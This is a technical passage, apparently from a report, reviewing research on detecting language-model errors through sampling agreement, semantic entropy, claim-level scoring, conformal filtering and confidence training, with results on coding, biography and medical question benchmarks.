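Agreement can be tested more cleanly with computer programs than with sentences, because software can run two programs on the same inputs and compare their behavior, without relying on an entailment model to group the answers correctly. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled ten programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They counted the tasks on which all ten programs behaved identically and failed the tests, an outcome they call detrimental semantic collapse.

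This happened on at least 3% of tasks in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, on 10% to 16% in the similar set MBPP, and on 18% to 32% in LiveCodeBench, which contains competition problems. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests expected the largest whole number. The model's reading is reasonable and counts as an error only because the task's writer meant something else.

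The antibiotic question has the same kind of gap, because it doesn't specify which hospital's drug list applies. Richter and Papadakis tested whether such flaws make the samples disagree, which would warn the user, by making versions of the tasks that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The samples became more varied on average, but on MBPP the share of tasks with ten matching wrong programs rose to between 23% and 55%.

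They also simulated an assistant that asks the user a clarifying question whenever its samples disagree. With GPT-4.1-mini, the assistant gave a wrong program without asking on 11% to 50% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the task set. A clinical assistant that asked for missing details only when its samples disagreed could fail in the same way.

More samples and higher temperatures reduced collapse somewhat. For GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, the rate of collapse was 52% with five samples, 32% with ten and 26% with 25. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 39% to 30% at no extra cost. It takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that any behaviour missing from them has a probability below 1%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13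 for ten samples per task. Even 300 matching samples would show only that the model rarely gives another answer.

### From small models to current ones

Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. A hospital can therefore infer little about a current model from the exact AUROCs and error rates of an 8-billion-parameter one.

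Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If this trend continues, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors in stronger models. GPT-4o-mini's low AUROCs for semantic entropy fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence because it is only one model and its size is not public.

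A strict threshold can be just as safe, or safer, when a larger share of a model's errors is undetectable. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and its samples agree on six of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. A larger model gets 12 wrong, and its samples agree on six of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. If each system answers only when all the samples agree, selective risk is 6/56, or 11%, for the small model and 6/86, or 7%, for the larger one. The larger model also answers 86 questions instead of 56. But the AUROC of this accept-or-withhold rule is 0.76 for the small model and 0.70 for the larger one, because the samples agree on a fifth of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's. A hospital that compared the two by AUROC alone would therefore choose the small model, even though it is the worse system.

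Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) did better on larger models and suggested that it could become competitive for very capable ones. That would favour asking a strong model to assess its own answers, but the method would still need testing on errors that the model makes consistently, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer may also rate it as true.

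## Experiments with long answers

A reply to a clinician may contain many claims, such as which drug to give, at what dose and for how long. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each right with probability 0.95. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A system that assigns 95% confidence to each claim is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who reads 95% as the chance that the whole answer is correct will be badly misled. For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would have to be right with probability 0.997.

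The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the 20 claims are always right together or wrong together, the answer is free of error 95% of the time. If every answer instead contains exactly one wrong claim, no answer is free of error. All three cases have the same claim-level calibration and the same average of one error per answer. We therefore need to know how often errors occur together to turn confidence in claims into confidence in an answer.

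### Why clustering whole answers fails

Semantic entropy treats each sampled answer as a unit, which suits answers with one main point. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used it to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one, and found that added details could make the score misleading. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model named Canberra almost every time, but several samples added a wrong region, an invented history or made-up statistics. "Canberra" alone doesn't entail those details, so two-way entailment failed and the samples fell into separate clusters. The entropy reached its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the capital.

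Long answers make splits like the one between "1998" and "1 October 1998" far more common. If two samples agree on each of 20 claims with probability 0.95, independently, they agree on all 20 only 36% of the time. With many more claims, each sample ends up in its own cluster. Ten samples then give an entropy of 2.30 for almost every question, so no threshold can separate good answers from bad.

Pishehvar and colleagues solved the problem by extracting a short final answer from each sample, such as the last number or sentence, and clustering only those answers. On school arithmetic, the resulting score detected a 1-billion-parameter model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. The method works for questions with one short answer. But the details added to "Canberra" were false, so the high entropy correctly signaled that the text as a whole was unreliable. Extraction removes that signal, although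 the user still reads the false details.

Formatting also affected the clusters. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer to help the entailment model. When Pishehvar and colleagues did this with the labels "Question" and "Answer", entropy rose even for nearly identical answers, apparently because the entailment model had not been trained on text in that form.

### Scoring one claim at a time

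The alternative is to split the answer into claims and measure uncertainty about each. Generating each sentence again is not enough, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, because a model may write about a person's family in one sample and profession in the next. Those samples differ in the order of the facts, which has nothing to do with whether the facts are right. Their procedure for long answers therefore has five steps:

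1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. Software clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

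The clustering rule is looser than the one for short answers. Two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "five days" can match "nitrofurantoin for five days". If more than half of the new answers contain words such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the maximum entropy.

Suppose the answer to the antibiotic question claims that treatment should last five days. Asked how long treatment should last, the model answers "five days" twice and "seven days" once. Counting the original claim, the split is three to one and the entropy is 0.56. If the other five questions ask about the drug or the infection, and all the answers to them agree, the claim's score is 0.56 divided by six, or 0.09. That score looks safe even though the model's answers disagree about the one thing the claim asserts. This is a real risk, since Farquhar and colleagues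 name question writing as the main source of errors in the procedure and report that questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim.

The procedure also requires many model calls. Checking an answer with 20 claims takes 360 new short answers, plus the calls that split the text and write the questions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biographies that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Hand labelling found that 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies were wrong. Semantic entropy separated wrong claims from right ones better than a version of P(True) did, and better than simply asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. After the most uncertain fifth of the claims was removed, accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with P(True). The experiment showed in 2024 that sampling could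 find errors in paragraphs. But it included only 45 errors, from 21 texts by a model that is now obsolete, so a hospital can't use it to predict how well the method would work on a current model.

### How much performance drops on long answers

Bakman and colleagues tested moved thresholds only on short answers, but they ran a larger experiment on claims in June 2025. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B each wrote 50 biographies from the FactScore-Bio set and answered 50 questions from LongFact-Objects, which covers 38 topics. Each model produced 1,049 to 1,780 claims per set, or about 21 to 36 per answer. GPT-4o-mini labeled each claim by judging whether Google search results supported it.

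Most uncertainty scores need a question and an answer, and a claim taken from a biography has no question of its own. The experiment compared three ways of supplying one:

- The naive strategy treats the claim as an answer to the original question, such as "Who is George Orwell?"
- Question generation writes a new question that the claim answers, such as "Who wrote the novel 1984?", and scores the claim as an answer to that.
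- Question-and-answer generation also has the model answer the new question, and scores this new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets a very high uncertainty score.

The last strategy generally worked best and the naive one worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the results nearly always helped. Part of the last strategy's advantage may come from its matching test, because a mismatch between the claim and the new answer is already a disagreement between two samples, regardless of which score is computed afterwards.

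Still, Bakman and colleagues found a "non-negligible" drop in the prediction rejection ratio from short answers to long ones. On trivia questions, the best single score reached 0.78 for Llama and 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini. The scores also did better on biographies than on the wider range of topics in LongFact-Objects. A hospital's questions would be more like LongFact-Objects in that they cover many subjects.

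The two experiments differ in the model's input when it answers a new question. Farquhar and colleagues include the text written so far, which keeps the context, but an early mistake can make all the new answers more likely to agree. Bakman and colleagues give only the new question, which avoids this problem but means the question must contain all the relevant context. For example, "How long should treatment last?" has no single answer unless the question also specifies the drug, the infection and the patient.

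The wording of questions matters too. One example in Bakman and colleagues' prompt turns a claim about the Great Depression into "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?" A model that tends to agree may answer "yes" to such a question every time, even when the claim is false. Farquhar and colleagues' prompt rules out yes-or-no questions.

### Finding the wrong claim within an answer

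Both experiments pool the claims from all answers before measuring how well a score ranks them. This can make a score look useful even when it doesn't help a reader find which claims in an answer to doubt. Suppose one answer has 18 right claims and two wrong ones, all scored 0.1, and another has ten right and ten wrong, all scored 0.5. Within each answer, the score can't separate right claims from wrong ones because every claim has the same score. Yet the AUROC for the 40 pooled claims is 0.74, since most of the wrong ones come from the answer with the higher score.

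*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured ranking both ways for more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used six kinds of task with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. Software can check every unit of these outputs, such as each number in a matrix, without a judge. For many models, the AUROC within a single output was between 0.45 and 0.7, which is not much better than guessing. Larger units, such as a whole row of a matrix, were easier to rank. Calibration depended less on the size of the unit.

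These tests measured confidence using token probabilities or the model's own statement, on tasks very different from clinical advice, so the AUROCs can't be applied to sampled answers about prescribing. They are still a reason to ask for within-answer results from anyone who proposes to highlight doubtful claims for doctors.

Amit and colleagues also found that replacing each raw confidence value with the accuracy of a group of units with similar values gave the best calibration but harmed the ranking. Reasoning made models more accurate but reduced AUROC by 23% in relative terms. Reasoning models also appeared better calibrated, but the researchers attributed this to the models' higher accuracy, based on a statistical analysis.

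Other measurements from 2026 compare answers by length. *TRACE* (2026) divides answers into short, medium and long groups, and finds that scores based on the probability of the whole sequence are more sensitive to accumulated token probabilities in long answers. Its own score, which needs only one generated answer, had the lowest Brier score in all three groups. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.)

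However, length is hard to separate from subject matter. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, reports response lengths for each question set and notes that they reflect how much reasoning the questions demand. Long answers may therefore be badly calibrated because their questions are harder. Dividing answers by length within one question set, as *TRACE* does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because harder questions within a set may also get longer answers.

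### Filtering out doubtful claims

With claim scores, a system can abstain in a milder way, by removing doubtful claims and showing the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a conformal method for this in 2024, which guarantees with a chosen probability that all the remaining claims are true. This is a much stricter requirement than a low average error rate among claims.

The method first finds the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims in each labelled answer. A threshold below that score would remove every false claim in the answer. Suppose a hospital has nine labelled answers and wants 80% of filtered answers to be free of false claims. It takes the lowest false-claim score from each answer and uses the second lowest of these nine scores as its threshold. The lowest false-claim score in a new answer from the same population then has an 80% chance of being above the threshold, by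 the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction, so the filter has an 80% chance of removing all the false claims in that answer.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested this method and an adaptive version of it in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They generated 300 long answers on each of eight topics with several models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4o labelled the claims. The uncertainty scores came from token probabilities rather than sampled answers. Claim-conditioned probability performed best of the six scores they tested.

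In the adaptive version, a small neural network learns from some of the labelled answers to predict the lowest false-claim score from the wording of a prompt. The method divides every score by this prediction and then applies a common threshold, so each prompt in effect has its own threshold. The table gives the share of filtered answers with no false claims, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The target was 80%.

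| Topic | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Biographies | 81% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Artworks | 75% | 81% | 65% | 81% |
| Books | 84% | 81% | 86% | 81% |
| Cities | 79% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
| Movies | 84% | 79% | 88% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 73% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Events | 78% | 82% | 74% | 78% |

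With one threshold, the guarantee held on average but not for each topic. People who asked Gemma only about artworks would have found a false claim in 35% of filtered answers instead of the guaranteed 20%. The weak topics also differ between models. Answers about cities fall just short of the target for Mistral but easily meet it for Gemma, so a hospital that replaces its model can't assume that the same subjects will need care.

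With the adaptive version, the average distance from the target fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. Setting a separate threshold for each topic did slightly better, but it needs a topic label for every question. The adaptive results also varied more across random splits, with a standard deviation within a topic of roughly 5 to 6 points instead of 3 to 5. A hospital has only one calibration set, so it could get less than the average improvement.

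Filtering removes most of the correct claims. On Mistral's answers, both versions removed about 82% of the correct claims, compared with about 84% of all claims, and left fewer than four claims per answer. On Gemma's, they removed about 81% of the correct claims. This happens because the score doesn't separate true claims from false ones well enough. When false claims have scores almost as low as true ones, removing all the false claims requires removing nearly everything. The adaptive version changes how the filtering is spread across topics but does little to reduce this loss.

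### Training a model to state its confidence in each claim

Another approach is to train the model to report a confidence for each claim, which requires only a single answer instead of repeated sampling. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to reason about a question, list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, and write an answer from the claims that pass a threshold. The answer shows the confidence beside each claim.

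The training has three stages. The model first learns the format from examples and from rewards for relevant, checkable claims. It then sees pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence values, and learns to prefer the output whose values better match the facts. In the last stage, each output earns a reward of

Σ_k (z_k − 0.6)

where z_k is 1 if evidence from a search supports claim k and 0 if not. A claim with probability p of being supported adds p − 0.6 on average, so the model gains by leaving out claims that are less than 60% likely to be supported. This stage doesn't apply the reward to the confidence values themselves, which protects what the model learned in the second stage.

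Liu and Wang introduced this separation because training for accuracy and calibration together failed. As the model became more accurate, it could get most of the reward by always reporting high confidence, and about 95% of its confidence values ended up above 0.9. The jointly trained model's AUROC on FactBench, a set of open-ended questions, was at most 0.621, compared with 0.667 for training in stages.

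The results for Llama 3.1 8B depend on the topic. On LongFact, the share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and AUROC from 0.591 to 0.669. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, and expected calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration on biographies to its uniformly low confidence and low accuracy, and they put more weight on AUROC. That emphasis is reasonable for choosing which claims to remove, but calibration matters when users see the confidence values, and an average gap of 19 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is large. The comparison also mixes two kinds of confidence, because the original model's values came from token probabilities and the trained model's from its own statements.

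The training does not give a model knowledge it lacks. After training, only 24.6% of the claims in the smaller Qwen3-4B's biographies were correct, so a system would have to withhold most of them.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) attach reliability labels to reasoning steps instead of claims. They break each step into claims, check those against search results, and label the step reliable if a large enough share is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The researchers train their model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, the share of supported claims had risen from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the answers added nothing new.

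Luo and colleagues tested five models on five question sets. Their main measure combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to an expected number K. The average score rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B to refuse whole questions instead reduced its average to 44.2, because a refusal contains no supported claims. Answers became longer when the experimenters switched labels from "unreliable" to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse.

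On the biography set, supplying documents helped much more than training. Training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 43.5 to 54.7, while giving the untrained model retrieved evidence raised it to 87.6. Combining training with retrieved evidence gave 89.9. For a hospital with a written guideline, putting the relevant page in the prompt may therefore help more than any method that estimates what the model can answer correctly without documents, though somebody still has to check that answers follow the page.

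### What happens to omitted facts

All these methods score only the claims that an answer contains. Suppose an answer recommends nitrofurantoin but leaves out a warning to check the patient's kidney function. Its claims may all be true and have low uncertainty scores, in which case a conformal filter will count the answer as a success. An empty answer also satisfies the conformal guarantee. Filtering can itself cause the omission. If the warning has a higher uncertainty score than the recommendation, a threshold between the two scores removes the warning and leaves the recommendation.

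The two training methods measure completeness only by counting supported claims. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the final answers of three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter, with no penalty as long as enough supported claims remained. If K is 10, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 1.0, while one with 36 claims, 30 of them supported, scores 0.91. The score doesn't depend on which facts are missing, so leaving out a warning lowers it no more than leaving out a date.

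Liu and Wang check answers against lists of reference claims and find the expected trade-off between accuracy and completeness. Raising the penalty in the reward from 0.6 to 1.0 made the model cautious, and its answers covered a smaller share of the reference claims. A stricter confidence threshold produces the same trade-off without retraining. For clinical use, the reference list would have to mark which claims an answer must not omit.

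Samples could help detect omissions, such as when 14 of 20 sampled answers mention kidney function and the displayed answer doesn't. The procedures described here would miss this disagreement because they only check claims in the displayed answer against the samples.

### When one error leads to another

Amit and colleagues show that errors in an answer cause further errors, so its claims are not independent. In their tests, models were more accurate early in an output than late. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. A hard question could produce the same pattern by making all the units difficult, so they also changed earlier units in the DNA task and had the model rewrite a later one. Each letter of DNA has one fixed partner, so a mistake in one place doesn't change the right answer in another.

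Inserting errors into the earlier text made the next unit less accurate, and correcting some errors made it more accurate, but by a smaller amount. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten units. Length had a separate effect, nearly all of which had appeared by about the 67th unit.

If errors cluster in this way, more answers are free of error than the independent calculation suggests, and the others contain more errors. For example, if answers average one error each and half have none, the other half average two. A system may then do better to withhold an answer with several doubtful claims than to remove those claims and trust the rest. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as an open problem.

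Claims from the same answer, like repeated questions about one patient, are not independent evidence. The 1,764 claims in the biographies Llama wrote came from only 50 answers. Conformal filtering accounts for this because its calibration counts each answer once.

### Errors in splitting and judging

The number of errors counted in an answer depends on how the answer is split into claims. In one of Bakman and colleagues' examples, Llama wrote that the actor Andrew Shue starred in the film *Mallrats* alongside Jason Lee and Jeremy London. The splitting step divided this into three claims: that Shue was in the film, that he appeared with Lee, and that he appeared with London. If Shue was not in the film, one mistake counts as three. Splitting true sentences finely makes an answer look more accurate.

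Splitting an answer too coarsely hides errors, because a claim that contains both a drug and a dose gets a single score for both. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every division GPT-4 made of the short biographies they studied. Bakman and colleagues used longer answers and needed a second round of splitting because the first often left several claims in one sentence.

A judge's errors add up over an answer, as the model's own errors do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of true claims as false, an answer with 20 true claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one such error. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones for 40 claims and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.898). In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a true claim as false, which makes a conformal filter stricter than necessary. The opposite mistake, marking a false claim as true, can break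 the guarantee, and 40 claims are too few to show that it is rare.

Liu and Wang, and Luo and colleagues, use the same checking procedure, VeriScore, both to label training data and to measure the results. A model's score could therefore also improve partly because the model learns to write claims that are easy to support under VeriScore. Human labels on the final answers would show how much of the improvement is real.

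Search results are also an unreliable guide to local practice. If national guidance supports "nitrofurantoin is the first choice", a web-based judge will mark the claim as true even at hospital B, where it is wrong. Training on such labels would teach the model to state high confidence in the wrong answer there.

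## Tests on medical questions and radiology reports

Doctors can catch errors that a web search or a general-purpose model would miss, and several studies of sampled answers had doctors label at least some of the results. Most of the questions come from examinations and teaching collections.

### Women's health examination questions

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health Using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) took 1,824 questions with answers from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They dropped 98 that didn't suit a short answer and 56 that needed an image or a table, which left 1,670. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question ten times. Specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology judged the answers to 105 of the questions. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence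 intervals.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,670 | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 0.62 (0.60–0.65) |
| The 105 judged by specialists | 0.97 (0.91–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.68) |

Semantic entropy performed better than perplexity for every question type, examination part and answer length. The discrete version did about as well, so a hospital that gets only text from its model could use it with little loss in performance.

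Better labels may partly explain why the AUROC is so much higher on the smaller set, since random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Under the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derived, a true AUROC of 0.97 would appear as 0.76 if 22% of the labels were wrong. But errors at that rate would also have lowered perplexity's AUROC. Its 0.62 on the full set would correspond to a true value of 0.72, yet it was only 0.57 with the specialists' labels. Random errors therefore can't be the whole explanation. The labels on the full set may have favoured short answers, which would inflate perplexity's AUROC, or the 105 questions may have been more clear-cut than the rest.

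The AUROC on the smaller set is also sensitive to individual errors. If a quarter of the answers in that set were wrong, a single confidently wrong answer could lower the AUROC by almost 0.04. The safer number for planning is 0.76.

Surprisingly, clustering succeeded on only 30% of the questions, yet the score was informative even where clustering was incomplete. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the software often fails to merge answers with the same meaning, ten samples that all give the right answer might land in clusters of 5, 3 and 2, with an entropy of 1.03 instead of zero. Ten samples that name several different wrong treatments might land in two clusters of two and six of one, with an entropy of 2.03. Both entropies are too high, but the wrong answers still have the higher one.

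When clustering works on some questions and not on others, any single threshold can mean different things for different questions, even if the AUROC is respectable. For example, a wrong answer whose samples divide cleanly, six to four, has an entropy of 0.67, so it looks safer than the right answer at 1.03.

### Diagnosis and treatment

*Large Language Model Uncertainty Proxies* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on clinical decisions, whereas examination questions about women's health also test facts. The study used 418 questions from US licensing examinations, rewritten to need a free-text answer; 200 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*; and 105 scenarios written for the study. Two physicians graded each answer without seeing the other's grade, and a third settled disagreements. The four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, are now old.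 Their accuracy ranged from 14% to 69% across models and question sets.

The researchers drew 15 samples per question and measured agreement in two ways. The first method converted each answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and scored how similar the 15 embeddings were. The answer whose embedding was nearest the average became the final answer. In the second method, GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many samples matched it.

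Embeddings ranked answers best, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, against 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4's counts of matching samples. But the embedding scores were badly calibrated as confidence estimates. Nearly all of them fell between 0.8 and 1.0, even on the journal cases, of which GPT-4 solved 32%. The scores were high because two answers about the same patient share much of their vocabulary even when they name different diseases. The counts tracked accuracy much better when read as percentages, with nine matching samples out of 15 taken as 60% confidence.

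Savage and colleagues recommend embeddings for users who have labelled cases to convert the scores, and GPT-4's counts for those who don't. The confidence values that models stated when asked were consistently too high.

Nearly all the scores worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. The best agreement score for GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment. For Llama 2 the AUROC fell from 0.77 on diagnosis to 0.56 on treatment, but for Llama 3 it rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Part of the reason may be that a patient usually has one main diagnosis but can have several acceptable treatments, and the graders accepted any answer as good as the reference. The antibiotic question is about treatment, so the treatment figures are the relevant ones.

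### How much the specialty matters

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended this work to ten open models and 1,810 questions across eleven specialties and six question types. The models wrote full answers but saw four options and had to name one. Testoni and Calixto calculated entropy from the letters chosen in ten samples, reshuffling the options each time. This avoids having to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, so a system without options would probably do worse.

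Semantic entropy was the best score overall, but at temperature 1 its AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The AUROC was 0.87 for both Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, and Llama 3.1 70B, although the small model answered 42% of the questions correctly and the larger one answered 78% correctly. If a threshold accepted the same share of right answers from both models, and the same share of wrong answers, the odds that an accepted answer was wrong would be five times as high for the small model.

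Testoni and Calixto also tested three OpenAI models. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in each specialty and the AUROC of semantic entropy for all three models.

| Specialty | Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, GPT-4.1 mini | AUROC, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Infectious diseases | 145 | 89% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
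| Neurology | 145 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Biomedical engineering | 143 | 89% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Occupational therapy | 189 | 89% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
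| Speech and language pathology | 130 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Some of this variation is noise. GPT-4.1 got about 18 of the 145 neurology questions wrong, and an AUROC of 0.75 based on so few errors has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way. Cardiology's lead over neurology could be due to chance, and it nearly disappears in the two smaller models. The high scores in paediatrics and clinical psychology look more reliable, because they appear in all three models.

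In speech and language pathology, the clearest case, every model from 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1 scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 94% in clinical psychology should do better in a neighbouring field, so a faulty answer key seems at least as likely an explanation as lack of knowledge. Wrong labels would also explain an AUROC of 0.50.

The paper's calibration figures for these OpenAI models should be treated with caution. For GPT-4.1 on speech and language pathology, the paper reports an average of expected calibration error and Brier score of 0.016. But the model's accuracy is 31% and its confidence score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the Brier score alone should be at least 0.21.

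Results also varied by question type. Definitions were easiest for most models, perhaps because they resemble encyclopaedia entries in the training data, and questions about procedures and operations were hard for all of them. On procedures, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM 70B had the highest accuracy, at 72%, but the worst calibration and discrimination. A department that chooses the model that is most accurate in its own field could therefore get the least reliable warnings of wrong answers.

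Testoni and Calixto then applied conformal prediction to the six common specialties, aiming for sets of answer options that contain the right answer 90% of the time. They used 20 samples per question and set the cut-off on separate validation questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the set included every option that appeared in at least 35% of the samples. These sets contained the right answer only 85.5% of the time overall and fell below 90% in every specialty. OpenBioLLM reached 90.1% overall but only 86.2% in infectious diseases. With 320 validation questions per specialty, Llama's shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The validation and test questions probably differed, even though both came from the same collection.

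They also tested a score that needs only one answer from a reasoning model. It counts the tokens, questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, and a regression trained on labelled answers converts these counts into a confidence. For two reasoning models, its AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.77, against 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy, and its calibration error was lower. This is good performance for a tenth of the sampling, but on the less common specialties the score helped only one of the two models.

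### Questions about medical images

Some models accept images as well as text, and the same scores apply to their answers. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 94 teaching cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with five answer options, and left out 236 cases that had no options. Four models answered every case 20 times at temperature 1 and stated a confidence each time.

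The researchers converted the entropy of the 20 sampled answers into a confidence score from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (unanimous). They also devised a combined score, which multiplies each option's share of the samples by the model's average stated confidence in it and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 samples choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48.

| Model | Accuracy, majority vote | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, combined | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, combined |
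|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.779 | 0.532 | 0.826 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.671 | 0.706 | 0.676 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.576 | 0.597 | 0.629 | 0.377 | 0.356 |

Han and colleagues favour the combined score, but the evidence for it is weak. They developed it on these same 94 cases, and its lead over plain agreement is small compared with the uncertainty. For GPT-5, the 95% intervals are 0.67 to 0.87 for the combined score and 0.65 to 0.86 for agreement.

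GPT-4o's repeated answers agreed with each other almost exactly as often as Gemini's did, but Gemini was right on 72% of cases and GPT-4o on 47%. A hospital that replaced Gemini with GPT-4o and kept the same threshold would get answers about as often, but many more of them would be wrong.

Generating twenty answers to one case took the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini an average of 29 and 18 minutes, respectively, although running the requests at the same time would shorten the wait. About ten samples were enough for stable results.

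Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested free-text answers, which the ultrasound study could not. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about 706 images. A public collection supplied 500 of them, with equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 were clinical images that needed a diagnosis. Each model answered each question 15 times at temperature 1, clustered its own answers, and then answered once more at temperature 0.1. A trained medical student marked this last answer and referred doubtful cases to two radiologists.

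With a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions and its accuracy rose from 52% to 76%. GPT-4.1 answered 71%, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 68%. (The paper's abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't fit the paper's results for the two collections.) The table breaks these results down by kind of question.

| Question | Number | GPT-4o, accuracy on all | GPT-4o, answered | GPT-4o, accuracy on answered | GPT-4.1, accuracy on all | GPT-4.1, answered | GPT-4.1, accuracy on answered |
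|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 125 | 82% | 114 | 84% | 83% | 115 | 85% |
| Plane | 125 | 71% | 105 | 79% | 76% | 117 | 78% |
| Organ | 125 | 70% | 75 | 77% | 81% | 110 | 84% |
| Abnormality | 125 | 14% | 11 | 36% | 13% | 31 | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 206 | 34% | 29 | 48% | 35% | 126 | 45% |

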